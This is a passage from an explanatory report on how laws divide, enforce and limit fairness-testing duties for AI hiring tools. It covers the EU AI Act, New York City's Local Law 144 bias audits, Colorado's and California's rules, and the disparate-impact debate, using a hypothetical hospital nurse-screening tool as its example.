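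Article 60a carries over most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, the time limit, withdrawal and liability. It does not carry over approval by silence, registration in the EU database or the requirement that outputs be reversible. The last omission is understandable, because the effects of a car failing to brake may be irreversible, but it makes quality-of-service harms more serious. If a car's cameras detect children or wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, a road test could injure people in those groups, so the developer needs strong results from a test track first. It is also unclear whether passers-by are participants who must consent, and national frameworks will have to specify this.

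### The argument over the delay

The amending regulation justifies the postponement by citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. That November, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the amendments as a targeted intervention that left the Act's core obligations unchanged.

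The lawmakers' reasons are stronger for some duties than for others. A company can reasonably want a standard before it decides how much remaining risk is acceptable or how to document its tests, but it can choose a fairness measure before testing, compare groups and write down what its target stands for without one. Article 4a already permits it to use the necessary data if it meets the conditions.

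The delay will also extend past the new dates for some systems. If a company has sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for others. A private hospital that buys a recruitment tool in 2029 should therefore ask when the supplier first sold that model and what has changed since, because the tool may be exempt from the Act's testing duties.

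## How testing duties can be divided, enforced and limited

A law that makes organisations test for unequal treatment must specify who tests, what counts as passing, whether the testers may work for the company, who sees the results, and whether anyone must approve the system before release. The EU AI Act gives most of the work to the provider and lets it choose the fairness measure. American governments have tried other combinations since 2021, and so far their experience is more useful for learning what goes wrong than what works.

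### Provider or deployer

The provider can inspect the model, and one good matched-case test by the provider serves all its customers. It can also combine hospitals' figures to study groups that are too small for one hospital to test. But the provider doesn't set any hospital's cut-off score or watch the hospital's recruiters at work, and combined figures can hide poor performance at a single hospital.

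Requiring deployers to test covers the system's actual use, but many deployers are small and know little about what they have bought. In April 2025, the White House budget office put such a duty on American federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, meaning roughly AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world results. If the supplier won't reveal the model or its data, the agency has to test some other way, for example by sending queries and studying the answers. A hospital could do the same with matched cases, so a supplier's secrecy is a poor reason not to test.

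The memorandum is weaker on fairness because it sets no fairness measure and allows agencies to waive the tests. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it.

If a law gives the company and the hospital the same testing duty, each can wait for the other to do the work. Giving them separate tasks avoids this, provided the company must also tell the hospital what it tested and what it left out.

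### A required result or a required procedure

A law that requires a result is easy to state and leaves the method to the people who know the system, but chance can affect whether a tool passes when groups are small. If a law banned any tool that selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, a hospital whose tool treated everyone alike and selected 20% of applicants would have about a 16% chance each year of breaking the rule for a group with 100 applicants. If the tool's true rates were 15% for that group and 20% for other applicants, it should fail, but it would pass nearly 40% of the time.

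A company could also reach the required ratio by adding a few points to one group's scores, without fixing anything. Congress banned such adjustments for employment tests in 1991.

A required procedure adapts better to different systems, and it penalises neglect rather than bad luck. But a company can follow every step, find a serious gap and release the tool anyway, or choose steps that are unlikely to find one. A middle course would be to let the company set its own limit on gaps before testing, then require it to explain in writing any release that exceeds the limit.

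### New York's bias audits

New York City specifies how bias in automated hiring and promotion tools must be calculated, but does not set a result the tools must achieve. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023.

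The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the category that does best. With invented figures for the nurse tool:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,500 | 330 | 22% | 1.00 |
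| Men | 500 | 88 | 17.6% | 17.6 ÷ 22 = 0.80 |

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If a hospital interviews only the top 400, and 300 come from group A and 100 from group B, group B's chance of an interview is a third of group A's.

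The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or where someone trained. The hospital hiring nurses is most worried about older applicants and those with foreign diplomas, and it could comply fully without examining either group. The auditor may also leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Their firm sells software for these audits, so they have no obvious reason to disparage the law.

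An impact ratio also does not show whether a tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions an AI interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for her English although she had answered only in German. A tool that scored everyone this inaccurately could easily have an excellent impact ratio.

#### How many employers complied

Employers published only 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total.

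These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may not use such a tool at all. The investigators called this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse ratios may also have decided that they were exempt and published nothing.

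In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT firm. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

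The department had received two complaints in two years. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants are often unaware that a tool is screening them, which may explain why so few complained, and the department had trouble spotting violations by employers that didn't disclose their use of AI. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), but they are a weak deterrent when so few employers expect anyone to check. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

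### Independent testers and public results

In-house testers have better access to the data, the model and the people who built it. Outside testers have less reason to ignore a finding that would cost the company money, and they don't share the company's assumptions about who uses the product.

New York requires outside auditors but does not clearly define their work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. The employer or its supplier also picks and pays the auditor, so auditors may win more business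 by being less demanding.

A regulator could weaken auditors' incentive to favor the companies that hire them by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fee. In-house staff could still run most of the tests, and the assigned auditor could repeat a random sample of them on the same version of the system.

Publishing test results lets applicants, journalists and researchers compare employers, but it gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish. Filing results with a regulator allows more detail, including trade secrets and counts too small to publish safely. But filing fails if nobody reads the reports, and the public would have no way of knowing. New York City requires employers to post audits on their own websites but not to file them, so the city has no list of who should have published. A law could require employers to file the full report with a regulator and publish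 a summary in a single public register, where a missing entry would be easier to spot.

### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

Approval before release is the only arrangement that can stop a harmful system before it affects anyone. It needs an authority with enough skilled staff, and it covers only the version and use that the authority examined. It also relies on evidence gathered before ordinary use, so it can miss problems that appear only once the system is in ordinary use.

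Liability after the fact addresses actual harm and costs careful companies little. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that an AI tool was at fault, and the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Liability can also discourage testing, because a written record of a disparity between groups may help someone sue.

#### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, but did not require official approval (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A deployer could presume that it had met this standard if, among other things, it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year. Anyone who discovered that a system had caused discrimination had 90 days to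 tell the attorney general.

The law never applied. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI law "with reservations" and urged changes so that it would not hamper new technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that advises businesses, describes the law's standards as vague and its governance requirements as burdensome. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. Even the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024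 law*, 2026).

Defenders of Colorado's earlier AI law object to the loss of its duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, which EPIC, a privacy organisation, lists in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The replacement's sponsors answer in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it still lets people learn why they lost a job or a home and correct mistakes, without being onerous for business.

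From a tester's point of view, EPIC has the better argument, because the new law does not require anyone to compare groups. But the old assessments might not have found much, since New York's experience suggests that many employers would have decided the old law didn't cover them.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. The company selling the nurse tool will have to tell the hospital about its intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and give notice of any update likely to affect its performance, so the hospital will know when to retest. The hospital must tell applicants about the tool, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and keep records for three years. (Much of health care is exempt from these duties, but hospitals' hiring is not.)

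Rejected applicants can also ask for human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, look at the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. Review may help individual nurses, but a reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool rejects foreign diplomas twice as often. The hospital need only keep records showing that it complied with the law, so they may contain no results by group.

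Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, an organisation generally gets 60 days to correct a violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The details are still in dispute. When draft rules went to a hearing in October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

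The law's liability provisions may create the greater pressure to test. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, and neither side can shift liability for its own discrimination to the other by contract. If the company warned that it had never tested its system on foreign diplomas and the hospital ignored the warning, the hospital would probably bear more of the liability.

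#### California's incentives to test

California's civil rights regulator has addressed the problem that employers' tests can be used as evidence against them. Under rules in force since October 2025, a court hearing a complaint about an automated hiring tool can consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the tool's data for four years. The rules don't require testing, but an employer that tested properly can cite the tests in its defence.

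California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They let people opt out of an automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Under an exception for hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). An employer would find it hard to defend the claim that its tool meets this standard without test results for each demographic group.

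The rules apply only to larger businesses and to tools that substantially replace human decisions. A tool is exempt if a person understands its output, analyses it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues casts doubt on this exemption, because people with that authority mostly followed biased advice. Raman, Shen and colleagues make the same criticism of New York's law in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025).

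### The dispute over judging fairness by group outcomes

Unlike laws against intentional discrimination, Colorado's 2024 law applied whether or not anyone intended to discriminate (The Colorado Sun, 2024). American employment law already had a similar rule, which lawyers call disparate impact. A practice that shuts out one group more than another can be unlawful even if nobody meant it to, unless the employer shows that the job requires it. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

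In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as little priority as the law allows (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints that September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The order mainly argues that outcomes can differ between groups without unfair treatment, and that employers who fear being sued over any difference will start choosing people by race to keep their numbers even, which would itself discriminate against individuals. A second order, on state AI laws, argues that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid differences between groups.

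Civil rights organisations reply that the law never required equal outcomes, because an employer can justify a requirement by showing that the job needs it. They also point out that a president cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue even if federal agencies won't. Intent is a poor test for software, since a tool like the medical risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied can harm a group without anyone intending it.

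An invented example shows what each side gets right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meet the written requirements | 500 | 300 |
| Selected | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 20% | 12% |
| Selection rate, those who meet the requirements | 40% | 40% |

New York's impact ratio would be 0.60, even though the tool selects qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate. Critics of disparate impact are right that the ratio alone does not show that the tool is unfair. But it is a reason to check whether the requirements are justified, and disparate-impact law provides a way to do that.

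Opponents of outcome-based liability also need outcome data. Someone who objects to racial preferences would want to know whether a hiring tool favoured Black candidates, as some models did in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. Supporters and opponents therefore both have reason to support measuring gaps between groups, though they will still disagree about how large a gap is acceptable and what an employer may do to close it.

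### General-purpose models

The nurse tool has an identifiable use, so a law can at least name the groups and decisions to examine. The maker of the language model inside it may also supply that model for chatbots, school software and insurance companies, and cannot foresee every use. Raman and colleagues argue that a law for such models should require the people at each level to collect and disclose the information that someone closer to the use will need, rather than fix an outcome such as a minimum ratio between selection rates.

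One proposal divides testing duties between the provider, who makes the model available, and the deployer, who builds it into an application. The provider would study how its development decisions later affect fairness, for instance which biases survive when a customer trains the model further. If it couldn't afford that research, it would disclose enough for outsiders to do it. It would also disclose who uses its model. The deployer would disclose what the application is for, which social groups its users belong to and how it adapts its answers to each user. It would also test the application before and after release. Sensitive details could go only to auditors and public agencies.

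They do not ask providers to remove all bias from the model. One reason is that a model unable to produce racist language might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred Black buyers, which is a good use of AI.

One reason for vendors to disclose their customers is that a shared model can wrongly reject the same people at every organization that uses it. Suppose five hospitals each wrongly reject a fifth of suitable nurses. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one in 3,000 suitable nurses who apply to all five will be rejected by all of them. If the hospitals use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each, one in five will be. No hospital could discover this from its own results, and a regulator could look for it only if it knew which hospitals shared a model.

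To decide what to test, Raman and colleagues sort evaluations by whether they happen before or after release, use real or artificial data, and rely on insiders or outsiders. A law should require a mixture, because each kind has blind spots. User reports, for example, come from real use but rarely reveal that a system leaves a group out, since users may not notice what is missing. They reject computing power as a threshold for deciding which systems to regulate, because a simple formula can do serious harm in lending or hiring. They would look at how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it operates and who bears the burden.

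Under the proposal, the recruitment company behind the nurse tool counts as the deployer because it builds the model into an application, although it is also the provider of the finished tool. The hospital has the applicants and the recruiters but no clear role. Unless a law gave it one, nobody would test the tool where it is used. The proposal is also deliberately limited to providing information. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability, and that collecting group labels can endanger people such as non-citizens. Another rule would be needed to stop a deployer that finds a serious gap between groups and carries on.

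### One duty for each stage

For a tool with a known use, a workable law could start with three duties. Each would fall on either the company or the hospital alone, so that neither can wait for the other to act, and each would leave evidence an outsider can check. The company would have the first two because it chooses the target and can spread the cost of testing over all its customers. The hospital would have the third because only it has the applicants.

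| Stage | Duty | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Check what the tool predicts against an independent measure of what it is supposed to find | Provider | A dated comparison of the two by group, filed with the regulator before development begins |
| Development | Run matched-case tests on the configured tool and give every customer the results | Provider | The test cases, version, settings and raw decisions, with a sample repeated by an independent tester |
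| Release | Run a silent trial and compare groups with the limits in a dated test plan | Deployer | Counts and confidence intervals by group, including a random sample of cases the tool did not select, filed in full and summarised in a public register |
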